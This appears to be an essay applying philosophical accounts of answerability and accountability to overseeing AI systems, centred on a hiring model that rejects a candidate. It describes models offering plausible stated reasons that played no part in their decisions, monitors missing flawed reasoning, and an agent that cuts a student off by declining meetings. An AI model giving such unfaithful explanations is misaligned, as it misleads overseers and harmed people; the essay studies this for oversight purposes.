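# Answerability in AI oversight: what to demand of systems that explain themselves

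## Attributability, answerability and accountability explained

Answerability is a term from moral philosophy, usually discussed alongside attributability and accountability. A person is answerable for an act when others can fittingly ask what reasons the person acted on. An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses the agent's own character or commitments. An agent is accountable for an act when others can fittingly blame or sanction the agent, or require the agent to put things right. Philosophers developed these terms for human beings, by thinking about spouses, thieves, racists and people with psychiatric conditions.

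Answerability now has a second use, because AI systems give reasons for what they do. A language model that screens job applications can also write a fluent explanation of its choices, and the people who check such systems treat those explanations as evidence. An overseer is any person, body or automated monitor with the job of checking an AI system and the power to act on the findings. A stated reason is whatever a model says, in any record, about why it did or will do something. The overseer has to work out what a stated reason is evidence of and who should take responsibility for it.

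Suppose a company uses a model to compare two candidates for a job. The model rejects one, and its stated reason is that the candidate lacks a certificate. If the advertisement asked for that certificate and the candidate doesn't have it, the stated reason is true and ought to count. But it may have played no part in the rejection. The actual cause could have been the candidate's age, a gap in the employment history, or a phrase in the application that no human reader would notice.

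### Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility

The three-way division comes from David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Gary Watson had separated attributability from accountability in 1996, and Shoemaker added answerability as a third form of responsibility. Shoemaker was criticizing a family of theories, descended from T. M. Scanlon's, which hold that being responsible for something means, roughly, being open to a demand to justify it. He argued that these theories conflate attributability with answerability and ignore the importance of accountability.

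Attributability requires the least of an agent. The trait or attitude has to belong to the part of a person's psychology that explains her motives in moral matters, whether or not she knows about it or approves of it. That is enough for others to judge her character, for example as generous or cruel, without asking her anything. Philosophers call these judgments aretaic appraisals, and people rely on them when they decide whom to deal with and how. In one of Shoemaker's cases, a serial killer's mother judges her son to be worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Her care reflects on her character, but Shoemaker thinks it would be pointless to ask her to justify it, because it never rested on reasons.

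An agent is answerable for an act or attitude only if it rests on the agent's own judgment about what counted in its favor. The fitting response is to assess that judgment, and perhaps to expect less of the person in future. Shoemaker illustrates the limits of this response with a married couple, George and Martha. Every year Martha hints at the anniversary present she would like, but George buys carnations, the flowers she likes least. She is disappointed and eventually gives up hinting, but she doesn't want him sanctioned. In a companion story, Martha finds proof that George has been having several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Here George is accountable, because he has flouted the basic demands of the relationship. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Angela Smith (2012) quotes Shoemaker as saying that to hold someone to account is "precisely to sanction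 that person", whether by an expression of anger, by public shaming or by something worse.

Shoemaker's *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015) sets out the requirements more exactly, and Matthew Talbert (2016) summarizes them in a review. Attributability requires a character, which consists of a person's commitments and cares. Answerability requires the ability to weigh an option against its alternatives, so the fitting question is why the agent did this instead of not doing it. Accountability requires some capacity for empathy, because the anger that belongs to it is a demand that the wrongdoer take up the victim's point of view.

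A person could meet one of these requirements and miss another. Shoemaker suggests that some people at the high-functioning end of the autism spectrum can compare reasons well enough to be answerable, while impaired empathy puts their accountability in doubt. For some adults with mild intellectual disabilities, criticism of their moral judgment may be out of place, but a demand that they feel what they have done may be entirely fitting. Psychopaths can be open to attributability responses, such as disdain for their cruelty, but still be poor targets for the responses that go with judgment and regard.

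Talbert is not sure the cases divide so cleanly. He points out that most people who call someone cruel already disapprove of that person, partly because of how the person is disposed to judge.

### Smith's reply

Smith argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her "rational relations view", a person is responsible for something if and only if it bears a rational connection to her evaluative judgments, which makes her open, in principle, to a demand that she justify it. A man's height has no such connection to his judgments, so the question "Why are you so short?" can only ask for a cause, not a justification. The person need not have thought consciously about her reasons, or even remember them, but she must have had them, and it must be reasonable to expect her to defend them.

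Smith argues that what Shoemaker calls attributability is not a form of responsibility. Her main counterexample is severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). The disorder explains a great deal about a person's motives and relationships, and other people take it into account when deciding how to deal with her, so it seems to pass Shoemaker's test. Yet most people would not hold her responsible for it. They also withdraw judgments about someone's character when they learn that the person has such a disorder. For example, someone who calls Joe a coward for not visiting an injured friend in hospital will take it back after learning that Joe has severe OCD.

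This argument is weaker than it first looks, because Smith's own theory may make a person with OCD answerable for their attitudes. She concedes in a footnote that these attitudes also appear to reflect evaluative judgments, however mistaken. She suggests that genuine disorders lack the right sort of rational connection, but leaves the full answer for elsewhere.

Accountability, on Smith's account, is just answerability in cases where someone has violated a specific obligation to others. She retells the anniversary story so that Martha finally snaps and asks George why he bothers. George and his conduct are the same as before, so Martha's outburst can hardly have changed the kind of responsibility he bears. Cases differ in the seriousness of the failure, the critic's relationship to the wrongdoer, and perhaps the critic's own moral standing. The retelling is a good argument against the idea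 that sanctions mark off a separate kind of responsibility. It is a weaker argument against Shoemaker's other way of distinguishing accountability, by the sort of norm the agent broke, and Smith complains that he uses both.

The dispute is hardest to settle over attitudes that conflict with a person's own judgments. Smith describes a woman who consciously holds egalitarian views but still finds herself treating an applicant's race as a reason not to hire them. If that reaction is independent of her judgments, as Shoemaker thinks some attitudes are, then it reflects badly on her but she can't be answerable for it. Smith thinks it makes perfect sense to ask her for a justification, because the views a person professes don't settle what she actually treats as a reason, and people often treat something as a reason without noticing.

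Shoemaker and an editor of the journal objected that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work counts against Smith's view, since Haidt argues that people often make up justifications for their moral reactions afterwards. Smith replied that the quick intuitions Haidt describes may themselves embody judgments, and that no experiment has yet settled the question. She also grants that exchanging examples won't settle it.

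Graham Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, tries to resolve this by looking at what people want when they ask "Why?". Sometimes they want information, and sometimes they want the person to defend or disavow the act. Hubbs borrows from Elizabeth Anscombe the case of a petty thief who, asked why he stole something, can only reply that he felt like it. The thief has no justification, but he accepts the question as fair and can still admit that the theft was wrong. (By contrast, a man who pumps water into a house without knowing that it is poisoned can reject the question "Why are you pumping poison?" because he didn't know he was doing that.) Hubbs argues that the killer's mother resembles the thief. She can't give up her care for her son, but she can agree that it is unjustified, so she is answerable even though she has no justification to offer.

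Hubbs saves the unified view, but his test lets in phobias, which Smith expressly excludes, because a man terrified of harmless spiders can also agree that his fear is unwarranted. An answer that amounts to "I can't defend this" also doesn't explain where the attitude came from. That is tolerable between spouses, but an overseer usually wants to know.

Philosophers still disagree about how many kinds of responsibility there are. In *Responsibility*, Shoemaker (2020) lists some theories that keep all three kinds, some that keep two and some that keep one, and concludes that the field has not agreed on a single question. *Answerability without reasons* challenges an assumption both sides share, arguing that the practice of treating people as answerable concerns practical standards more fundamentally than it concerns reasons.

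An overseer can work without settling this dispute, but it would matter if Smith were right. Nobody could then condemn a model's character without involving its reasons. Calling the hiring model prejudiced, in the sense that a manager can be prejudiced, would imply that the rejection rested on a judgment that calls for justification. If the model makes no such judgments (whether a model can be answerable at all is a separate dispute), then "prejudiced" describes a defect, like that of a bathroom scale that reads heavy, and any moral criticism has to be directed at people.

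Penalties would need no separate theory either. Once the overseer knows whose judgment the decision reflects, the remaining questions are how bad the failure was and whether this overseer is the right one to respond. On Shoemaker's view, the overseer must establish more, because knowing that a decision is in character doesn't determine who can be asked for reasons or who is liable to sanction.

Smith's point about the egalitarian employer is useful whoever wins. Even a sincere and fully answerable person can be wrong about her own reasons.

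### Good justifications, false explanations

A justifying reason is a consideration that counts in favor of a decision, whether or not it influenced it. An explanatory reason is a consideration that did influence the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) makes nearly the same distinction, but calls the first kind "normative" and the second "motivating". It reserves "explanatory" for a further class of facts. For example, Desdemona's supposed infidelity motivates Othello to kill her, but she is faithful, so the fact that explains the killing is that he believes she isn't. For oversight, the most important distinction is between considerations that influenced a decision and those that only count in its favor.

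The same encyclopedia entry describes a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to have it, but she introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she told the legislature that she did it for children's health, her account of why she acted would be false, even if all her claims about obesity were true and the tax were the right policy. No amount of research into obesity would expose the falsehood. An overseer therefore cannot tell from the quality of a justification whether it is also the explanation.

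A person can honestly give a reason for an action that isn't the reason she acted on. She may have two reasons to vacuum the house early in the morning: she won't have time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbor. She can be aware of both and act on only one. If she then mentions her busy schedule, she is giving a reason she really had, but it may not be the one she acted on.

A version of this arose in American employment law when Christine McKennon, who had worked for a Nashville newspaper company for some 30 years, alleged that it had discharged her because of her age. After discharging her, the company discovered evidence of wrongdoing on her part. Justice Kennedy framed the question for the Supreme Court as whether such evidence bars an employee from all relief when it would have led to a lawful dismissal anyway. Nobody had yet proved the age discrimination. The company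 and the lower courts assumed it for the purpose of the company's motion, according to *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co. Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. *High Court Rejects Defense Used in Job-Discrimination Cases* (Walsh, 1995) reported that the justices unanimously refused to let employers escape liability by going back through personnel files for misconduct.

The misconduct might well have justified a dismissal, but it can't explain this one, because the company didn't yet know about it. The case of the rejected job candidate is harder. The model had the whole application in its input when it decided, so the order of events doesn't rule out the missing certificate as the reason for the rejection.

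### Where a model's stated reasons come from

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it runs the text so far through many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one and adds it to the text. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is text that the model generates this way before its answer. The trace becomes part of the input, so it can shape the answer. But the candidate's application is also still in the input, and an age or a name in it can influence the verdict without being mentioned in the trace. An after-the-fact explanation is text that the model generates when someone asks about a decision it has already made. The input now includes the decision and the question, and the model generates the kind of reply that its training made likely. Within one unbroken conversation, some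 internal results from earlier steps may still feed into that reply. In a new session, the model has only the written record. Nothing in how the model generates a trace or an after-the-fact explanation forces the words to match the computation that produced the decision.

This does not mean that stated reasons are usually wrong. When a model writes out the steps of a long sum, for example, those steps often help produce the answer. But a model can also give a plausible reason that played no part in its decision, because it has learned from human writing that includes many respectable explanations for turning down an applicant. It could write "lacks the required certificate" because the missing certificate decided the matter or because the phrase suits a rejection letter. The wording would be identical in both cases, so an overseer could distinguish them only by testing faithfulness, meaning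 how far a stated reason reflects the process behind the decision.

### What to ask about the rejected candidate

To assess attributability, the overseer would ask whether the rejection reflects something stable in the model or only the quirks of one prompt. A single application can't show this, so the overseer needs to test many, with the instructions worded in different ways, to see whether the model keeps rejecting similar candidates. If the company's instructions told the model to insist on certificates, however, the pattern reflects the company's commitment rather than the model's.

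Answerability requires asking which considerations influenced the rejection and whether those considerations justify it. These questions are easy to confuse, and they match Hubbs's two uses of "Why?". Someone who asks for information needs the explanatory reason, so a good justification that played no part in the decision is a wrong answer. Someone who demands that the decision be defensible needs a justifying reason, and if nobody can supply one, the company should withdraw the decision, whatever caused it. Shoemaker's comparative question, why this candidate and not the other, is also useful. If the successful candidate lacks the certificate too, its absence cannot by itself explain the choice, and the overseer can quickly check this in the two applications.

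Accountability concerns who has to put things right, by reopening the application, compensating the candidate, changing the system or taking a penalty. Policy documents often use the word more broadly. *Follow the Norm* (2026) adopts a definition from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, who treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor owes the forum an explanation and a defense of what it did, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgment. This definition includes answerability. An overseer working from such a document should check whether it requires reasons, remedies or both, since a company can give many reasons without offering any remedy.

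A truthful explanation doesn't remove the duty to repair the harm. If the certificate did decide the outcome but the company should not have required it, the stated reason is accurate, and the company should still reconsider the candidate. The company may not be excused even if nobody there was careless. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that the person who sets an AI agent's terms in advance bears "strict" moral answerability for what the agent then does, regardless of fault, because that person had the earlier opportunity to take precautions.

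## Deciding who should answer: the model, the deployer or the developer

The rejected candidate could ask three parties why the application failed: the model, the company that used it for hiring (the deployer), and the company that built it (the developer). In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) exclude the model as a responsible party from the start. They accept that an AI system can cause harm and have a task, but hold that it can't have duties, because no legal system treats it as a person and most philosophers don't regard it as a moral agent. They accept institutions as responsible parties, but only because institutions consist of people who can choose what to do.

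That is the majority view, and for practical purposes it is probably right about current models. But some of the usual arguments for it are weak, and they don't apply equally to attributability, answerability and accountability.

### Whether a model meets the conditions

Attributability is the easiest kind of responsibility to claim for a model. Shoemaker requires only a character made up of commitments and cares, and training leaves a model with dispositions that show up across many prompts. If a hiring model marks down career gaps however the company words its instructions, the resulting rejection is in a sense typical of that model. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) dismisses the idea in a clause because attributability involves evaluating an agent's character. This is too quick, since the question is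 whether stable dispositions can amount to a character. A better objection is that a person who cares about something is glad when it goes well and upset when it goes badly, and a steady tendency to mark down career gaps is no evidence that the model has either reaction. An overseer can leave this open, because the pattern helps predict the next rejection either way.

The case for model answerability is stronger than the majority view suggests. Shoemaker's test is whether an agent can weigh an option against its alternatives. A language model can compare two applications, list what counts for and against each, and change its verdict when someone points out a mistake. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) also describes a modest, "functional" sense in which any such system has reasons. In this sense, a system's reasons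 are the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output, and the system doesn't have to be aware of them.

Porter and colleagues reply that AI systems are not voluntary actors, because they can't choose to act otherwise. That isn't a strong argument against answerability. Models do refuse requests, and if the argument is that training and input together determine the output, a determinist would say something similar about people. Smith's account doesn't require a choice anyway. The egalitarian employer in her example never chose to treat race as a reason, but Smith still thinks it makes sense to ask the employer to justify it.

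The functional picture covers too much. A simple scoring program that deducts points for a missing certificate also has reasons in this sense, but nobody would ask it to defend itself, so having functional reasons can't be enough to make something answerable. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a post on an online forum, suggests why language models seem different. Before they existed, anything that could give reasons could also be held responsible for what it said, so nobody needed to check whether the two abilities always go together. People tested for responsibility by asking for reasons, and language models have learned to reproduce the practice of giving them.

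The case against holding a model accountable is much stronger. Someone replying to the post points out that a language model can't make amends, pay a penalty or be compelled to do anything, and that it doesn't persist as a coherent thing. Shoemaker also requires some capacity for empathy, which is at best unproven for any model. Lima and colleagues, however, report two proposals for a weaker kind of accountability. Bernd Stahl suggests treating computers as "quasi-responsible" where that serves a social purpose, and Mark Coeckelbergh suggests holding machines "virtually" responsible to the extent that they appear to be moral agents. Defenders of legal personhood for AI can add that the law already holds corporations liable, but a corporation pays out of its own assets, and the people who run it mind losing them. A developer can, and often should, retrain or withdraw a faulty model, but that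 is repairing a product, and the developer bears the cost.

### Standing behind a reason

Whether a model can be answerable depends largely on whether it can stand behind the reasons it gives. According to the philosopher Robert Brandom, to assert something is to undertake a commitment. Other people then keep score by working out what follows from the claim and challenging the speaker when it clashes with something else she has said. She is entitled to the claim only as long as she can defend it; otherwise she has to repair it or take it back. For example, a recruiter who says that a candidate failed for lack of a certificate has to explain the difference if she hired someone else without one.

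In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applied this standard to a single exchange with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in November 2025. Asked in the opening prompt whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, the model recommended regulation instead, partly because adults should be free to choose and partly because AI companions can give "genuine comfort" to isolated people. Muhammad then tested this answer in two ways.

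One prompt required the model to reconsider its position using the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model called these concerns serious, compared AI companions to social media and dating apps, and kept its conclusion. Muhammad objects that if companies are manipulating lonely people, those people are choosing less freely, so the model should have revised its appeal to free choice or explained why the comparison still held. The other prompt stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model agreed that this would contradict its earlier claim about comfort and said that prohibition would become "more defensible" if the harm were severe and widespread. But it never said that the claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described how a rational agent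 would revise its view but did not quite revise its own.

This is weak evidence about language models in general, because it comes from one conversation on one topic, with no human participants for comparison. Many thoughtful people think regulation is the right response to manipulative targeting, so keeping that conclusion doesn't show a lack of commitment. The result of the last prompt is even harder to interpret, because the studies were hypothetical. A careful person would also answer "if that were so" and would be right not to withdraw a claim about the real world because of them. Muhammad concedes that the test is narrow and that many people would hedge in the same way.

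Muhammad's reply to this concession is more persuasive than the test. When people lose track of their commitments, others can still hold them to what they said. Nothing comparable binds Claude, and the reader mostly supplies any continuity between its answers. Suppose the hiring model, when challenged, says that it was wrong to count the missing certificate and won't do so again. A new session starts without that conversation unless someone has stored it and added it to the input. A human recruiter might break the same promise, but she would be responsible for breaking it.

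A deployer could narrow this gap by keeping a record of everything the model has committed to do, including that record in every later session and checking the outputs against it. But at present the deployer would decide which commitments to store and when to delete them, so the deployer would be answerable for them. It would be harder to decide who should answer for the commitments of a system that maintained its own record for months and used it to correct itself when challenged.

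### Whom people blame

Members of the public seem to want justifications from machines, whatever philosophers decide. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) studied this in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, using decisions about bail (release before trial). They drew 100 real cases from the records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial tool called COMPAS had scored from 1 to 10 for risk. They turned scores of 5 or below into advice to grant bail and higher scores into advice to deny it.

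In one study, 200 participants read about a judge who took advice from an AI program or another human judge and always followed it. In a second study, 194 participants read about an AI program or a human judge making the decision alone. Each participant saw eight cases, four with a human and four with an AI program, and learned whether each defendant later reoffended. They then rated how much they agreed with statements about the adviser or decision-maker, on a scale from −3 to 3. The statements covered eight notions of responsibility, with blame and praise counted as one. Answerability was measured by the statement that the adviser or decision-maker "should justify" the advice or decision.

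The table shows the estimated difference between ratings of humans and ratings of AI programs. A positive figure means participants agreed more strongly when the statement was about a human, and "n.s." means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Notion of responsibility | Advisers | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability: should justify the advice or decision | 0.17 | −0.02 (n.s.) |
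| Task: has the job of preventing harm | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Obligation: should ensure that no harm happens | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Authority: is in charge of preventing it | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Power: has the necessary skills | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Cause: brought about the outcome | 0.12 (n.s.) | 0.09 (n.s.) |
| Blame | 0.11 (n.s.) | 0.03 (n.s.) |
| Praise | 0.13 (n.s.) | 0.46 |
| Liability: should compensate those harmed | 0.12 (n.s.) | −0.05 (n.s.) |

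Participants agreed with the answerability statement more than with any other, for both humans and AI programs. Blame and liability got the lowest ratings for both, which makes the similar figures for blame less striking. The participants were also younger, better educated and more liberal than the American population.

Participants who agreed that an AI program should justify its decision may have meant that the program itself owed the defendant an answer. Or they may have meant that a court shouldn't use a program that can't give reasons, which is a demand on the court and the developer. The second reading fits the other results better, since participants were much less willing to say that the program had the authority or the skills for the job. It also fits Lima and colleagues' conclusion that such systems need to be interpretable.

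A year later, in the 2022 paper, Lima and colleagues warned that meeting this demand with after-the-fact explanations could backfire. Following Scanlon, they treat blame as a response to the reasons on which someone acted, so a system that appears to give its reasons also appears to be something one can blame. They add that citing reasons makes an act look intentional, and people blame intentional acts more. Explanations also make a system look capable, and people blame those who seem able to have prevented the harm. Lima and colleagues worry that blaming the system makes the designers' part harder to see, though they don't say that the system deserves the blame.

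Explanations could also shift blame to the person who receives them. Telling an applicant "with more collateral, you would have got the loan" suggests that the applicant controlled the outcome, even if they had no way of getting more collateral. Designers choose which explanations people see, so they could deliberately use the system or the applicant as a scapegoat. The paper recommends models that people can follow directly over models whose decisions are explained afterwards. Where such explanations are unavoidable, it suggests that they might have to come with a statement that the system lacks agency.

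Three of the same researchers then tested part of this prediction, and it failed. In three studies with 1,153 participants, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found that simple explanations made no difference to how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. When the explanation was plainly discriminatory, citing race or gender for example, people blamed the developers and users more but didn't blame the system more. Blame for the system depended mainly on whether participants thought a machine was a suitable thing to blame in the first place. (An older study that they cite had found that people blamed users less when a machine explained its mistake, so the evidence doesn't all point one way.)

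This counts in favour of explanations, since a discriminatory reason directed attention to the humans. But an explanation can do that only if it mentions the discrimination. "Lacks the required certificate" would not direct attention to them, even if the candidate's age had decided the outcome. The studies also used simple explanations, and they don't show how people react to a model that gives fluent justifications through a long conversation. Nor do they weaken the warning about deliberate scapegoating, because it concerns what designers choose to show.

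### What a human reviewer needs

If the model can't take responsibility, one solution is to have a person make the final decision. Baum and colleagues (2022) argue that this works only if the person has access to the system's reasons. In their example, Herbert is a human resources manager whose company uses a hiring system that recommends against April, a Black applicant, because it is biased against Black women. The system is accredited, so Herbert reasonably trusts it and rejects her.

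The argument depends on the epistemic condition, a common requirement in philosophy. An agent is directly responsible for an act only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, under the description that matters. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't to blame for discrimination. If he had seen that the system gave weight to her university, her hobbies and her zip code, he might have noticed that the university was historically Black and become suspicious.

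In a second version of the story, Herbert has read the applications himself and put April among his top three, but the system leaves her out of its own. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Without the system's reasons, Herbert can't tell which, so his choice to follow or overrule the recommendation is arbitrary. The authors add that there would be no point in having the system if it were useful only when it agreed with him. This overstates the case a little, because agreement from an independent source can reasonably make someone more confident. They concede that a track record could sometimes settle the disagreement too, although it is hard to establish one for a task like picking the best applicant.

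They also say that Herbert needs an explanation listing the considerations that counted for and against April, how heavily each one counted, and whether any canceled another. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system might treat the bribe as evidence of bad character, or it might just stop counting the Yale degree in her favor. If Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he can't tell which it did. He might agree with one judgment and reject the other.

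The paper argues against holding the developer responsible instead, because so many people contribute to a system that it may be impossible to single anyone out, and because developers often can't foresee a particular biased output. The system might even be the least biased one that anybody could have built. The paper accepts that full automation may still be justified when the stakes are low or there is no time for a person to intervene.

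The argument shows that a reviewer needs explanatory reasons, and the authors say that a reason explanation must refer to what actually contributed to the recommendation, "and not to confabulations". A language model's stated reason is not guaranteed to do this. If the model cites the certificate when the zip code determined the recommendation, Herbert may be worse off than with no explanation, because he now has a respectable reason not to look further.

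### Answering without fault

On this account, an uninformed Herbert isn't to blame for discriminating against April, but someone may still owe her an answer. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that a person can be morally answerable for a harm without being at fault, if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability.

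In the standard example, from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who has taken every reasonable precaution runs over a child. Anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against accidents, so the driver meets both conditions. In Kiener's view, the parents are entitled to ask him what happened, and he has to tell them what care he took and acknowledge his part in the death. He may need to say only that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. He can escape blame by showing that he took due care, which would make no difference under strict liability in law.

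Kiener's argument borrows from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today but can't now has a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologizing. The driver can no longer protect the child, and the next best thing includes answering to the family. If he shrugged the death off as bad luck, he would disrespect them. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, not as a proof. An earlier paper, *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), sets up the lorry driver's case as a paradox of three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true. It also defends the idea of strict answerability against the charge that it contradicts itself.

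Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the driver has no policy he ought to revise. He also argues that being answerable requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what one did, which the driver never had. In their 2026 paper on overseeing AI agents, Baum and colleagues reply that the driver had a different kind of opportunity. He had no chance to respond at the moment of the accident, but he could have taken precautions beforehand, which is a way of responding to the same reasons.

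Shoemaker could reply that this makes the driver answerable for his precautions, which were fine, and not for the death. Anything else the driver owes the family might then be a matter of decency. An overseer can accept either view, because under both, someone must account for the precautions.

When AI is involved, the difficulty may be that too many people qualify. If a self-driving lorry hits someone, engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users all played a part, and Kiener argues that many of them may be answerable at once. The 2026 paper offers a way to sort this out, starting with the principal, the person who sets an AI agent's instructions and limits. In one of its examples, the principal is the head of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence and, over time, declines so many meetings that it cuts a student off from supervision.

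The student can require the head of the group to respond. The head might justify the pattern, or admit that it was wrong but offer an excuse. She might also show that it fell outside what her role required her to guard against, or that the agent didn't cause it. If she can do none of these, she should acknowledge what happened or apologize. The student is still entitled to a response even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed. If the system failed to follow reasonable instructions, the provider (here, the developer) has to answer. Sometimes the head and the developer must both answer, each for the whole harm. On this account, one party's responsibility does not reduce another's.

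In the hiring case, if the company told the model to insist on the certificate, the company should answer for that requirement. If the model ignored its instructions and went by age, the developer should answer too, and the company should still say how it checked the system. But the account is explicitly limited to a single human principal and doesn't yet extend to institutions. A hiring company has recruiters, managers and a purchasing department, and each can shift responsibility to the others. The obvious remedy is to name in advance a person who will answer. Kiener (2025) also offers an account of "taking responsibility", on which someone could acquire obligations by stepping forward.

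The 2022 paper by Baum and colleagues is about blame, and it says that Herbert isn't responsible without an explanation. Their 2026 paper is about owing an answer, which people can do regardless of fault. The two papers therefore don't conflict, and without the system's reasons, Herbert may be blameless and still have to answer to April. This gives reviewers an awkward incentive to avoid seeing the reasons, because they are harder to blame if they never do. The usual reply is that people can be at fault for their own ignorance, but that applies only if they should have asked.

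### Evidence or an answer

Kiener contrasts an answerable person with an eyewitness, who only reports what happened. The driver owes the parents a justification, while a bystander can help them by describing the accident but doesn't have to justify anything to them. A model's stated reasons could be an answer that the model itself owes, or evidence for the people who owe one.

It is better to treat current models' stated reasons as evidence. Even "eyewitness" may be too generous a term for a model that can consult only the written record. Muhammad similarly recommends using a model's explanations to support decisions in high-stakes settings, while leaving responsibility with people who can be held to what they say.

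The choice affects when the company has met its duty to answer. If the model were the party that owed the answer, the company could forward its explanation to the candidate and claim that the candidate had been answered. If the explanation is only evidence, the company still has to give its own account, and it should prefer test results or logs wherever they are more reliable than the model's explanation. A false explanation from an answerable model might be a lie or self-deception and could deserve reproach, but a false explanation treated as evidence is an error for someone to find and correct, whether or not the model was sincere. On that view, an overseer who gets no explanation is missing data and has not been wronged by the model.

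Other conclusions hold whether or not the model is answerable. The overseer has to check whether the stated reason is faithful, since answerable people also get their own reasons wrong. The candidate's claim to a remedy doesn't depend on the model's moral status. The company can't escape its obligations by insisting that the model is answerable too, because adding another answerable party doesn't reduce them.

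Brandom's account also applies to the recruiter who passes on the model's explanation. If she writes to the candidate that the missing certificate was the reason, she has made the claim herself, even if she copied it from the model. If a test later shows that the certificate made no difference, she has to take it back.

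## Specifying the answer: which reasons, at what time, in which record

A company that accepts its duty to answer the rejected candidate can still send a letter that reveals nothing, such as "Other applicants were a closer match." That is a reason of sorts, but nobody could show that it was false. To get a better answer, an overseer has to specify what kind of reason counts, when someone should record it, which record it should come from and what it must contain.

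### Explanatory or justifying reasons

An engineer who wants to fix the hiring model needs explanatory reasons. If the model was reacting to the candidate's age, an excellent argument for requiring the certificate won't help her find the fault. Baum and colleagues (2022) add that explanatory reasons can be false. If a person eats spinach in the mistaken belief that it is a good source of iron, a list of the facts that favor eating spinach would leave out that belief.

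Engineers debugging a system sometimes need to know more than the system's own reasons. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises the question of whether explanations of AI should resemble the reasons people act on or the wider facts that explain their actions, such as Othello's false belief about Desdemona. For example, if the software that converts applications into text dropped the page with a candidate's certificate, "lacks the certificate" would faithfully report what the model relied on. But the engineer would need to fix the converter, which the model had no information about.

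An appeal requires both kinds of reason, the company's justification for the decision and its actual cause. If the company gives only a justification, such as a missing certificate, the candidate might spend a year earning it, reapply and be rejected again because of their age. A candidate who learns only the cause, say a gap in employment, doesn't know whether the company considers that a proper ground for rejection. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's observation that a reason typically invokes a rule broader than the decision itself. A company that cites a missing certificate implies that it also rejects other people who lack one, so the candidate can look for exceptions.

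Someone who authorizes an act in advance mostly needs justifying reasons. When an AI agent asks a manager to approve a payment, the manager needs to know whether the payment is due. Likewise, the corrupt Chancellor's colleagues could pass her sugar tax on its merits. But if the manager gives standing permission for a thousand future payments, she also needs to know which reasons the agent responds to, because the reason that justifies this payment may not apply to the next one.

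Blame depends on what influenced the decision and what the people involved could have known. A justification that nobody acted on establishes neither, just as misconduct discovered after a dismissal can't have been the reason for it. Finding a discriminatory cause doesn't settle who is to blame either, since a reviewer like Herbert may have had no way of seeing it.

Reviewers are probably most likely to accept a justification as an explanation when they already agree with the decision. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found something similar in eight language models that checked other models' reasoning. Giving these monitors the correct answer raised the share of errors they caught by about 30 percentage points when faulty reasoning led to a wrong answer, but there was no evidence that it helped when faulty reasoning led to a right one. A recruiter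 who would have rejected a candidate anyway might also miss that the model rejected them for a bad reason.

The opposite mistake is to treat an explanation as a justification. A company could show exactly how much weight the model gave to a gap in employment, and the candidate could accept every figure and still object to the policy.

### Before, during or after the act

When a system gives its reasons before it acts, the overseer can still stop it, and nobody can tailor the reasons to the outcome. Baum and colleagues (2026) describe how to do this for an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour, where approving each one would defeat the purpose of having the agent. The person in charge writes down what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must hand a case back to a human. Unfamiliar situations, high stakes and uncertainty above a set threshold can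 trigger a handover. An overseer could require advance reasons for those cases alone.

In hiring, the company can do part of this by fixing its criteria before the first application arrives. A dated list that includes the certificate doesn't prove that the model applied that requirement, but it shows that nobody invented it afterwards. A reason given in advance is only a forecast, though, and an agent may meet something unexpected and act on that instead. Asking for reasons first can also change the decision.

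Records made during the act include the reasoning trace and, for some agents, short progress notes. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* gives an example in which the model writes that a program never renews an expired login token and that it is about to edit the file responsible. An overseer who reads such a note in time can intervene. But each note covers only one step, and a series of reasonable steps can still add up to unreasonable behavior. Baum and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that has a good reason each time it brakes or merges but ignores the passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Their agent that declined students' meetings also had a plausible reason for each refusal, such as a full calendar, but the harm to the students became visible only over a whole week.

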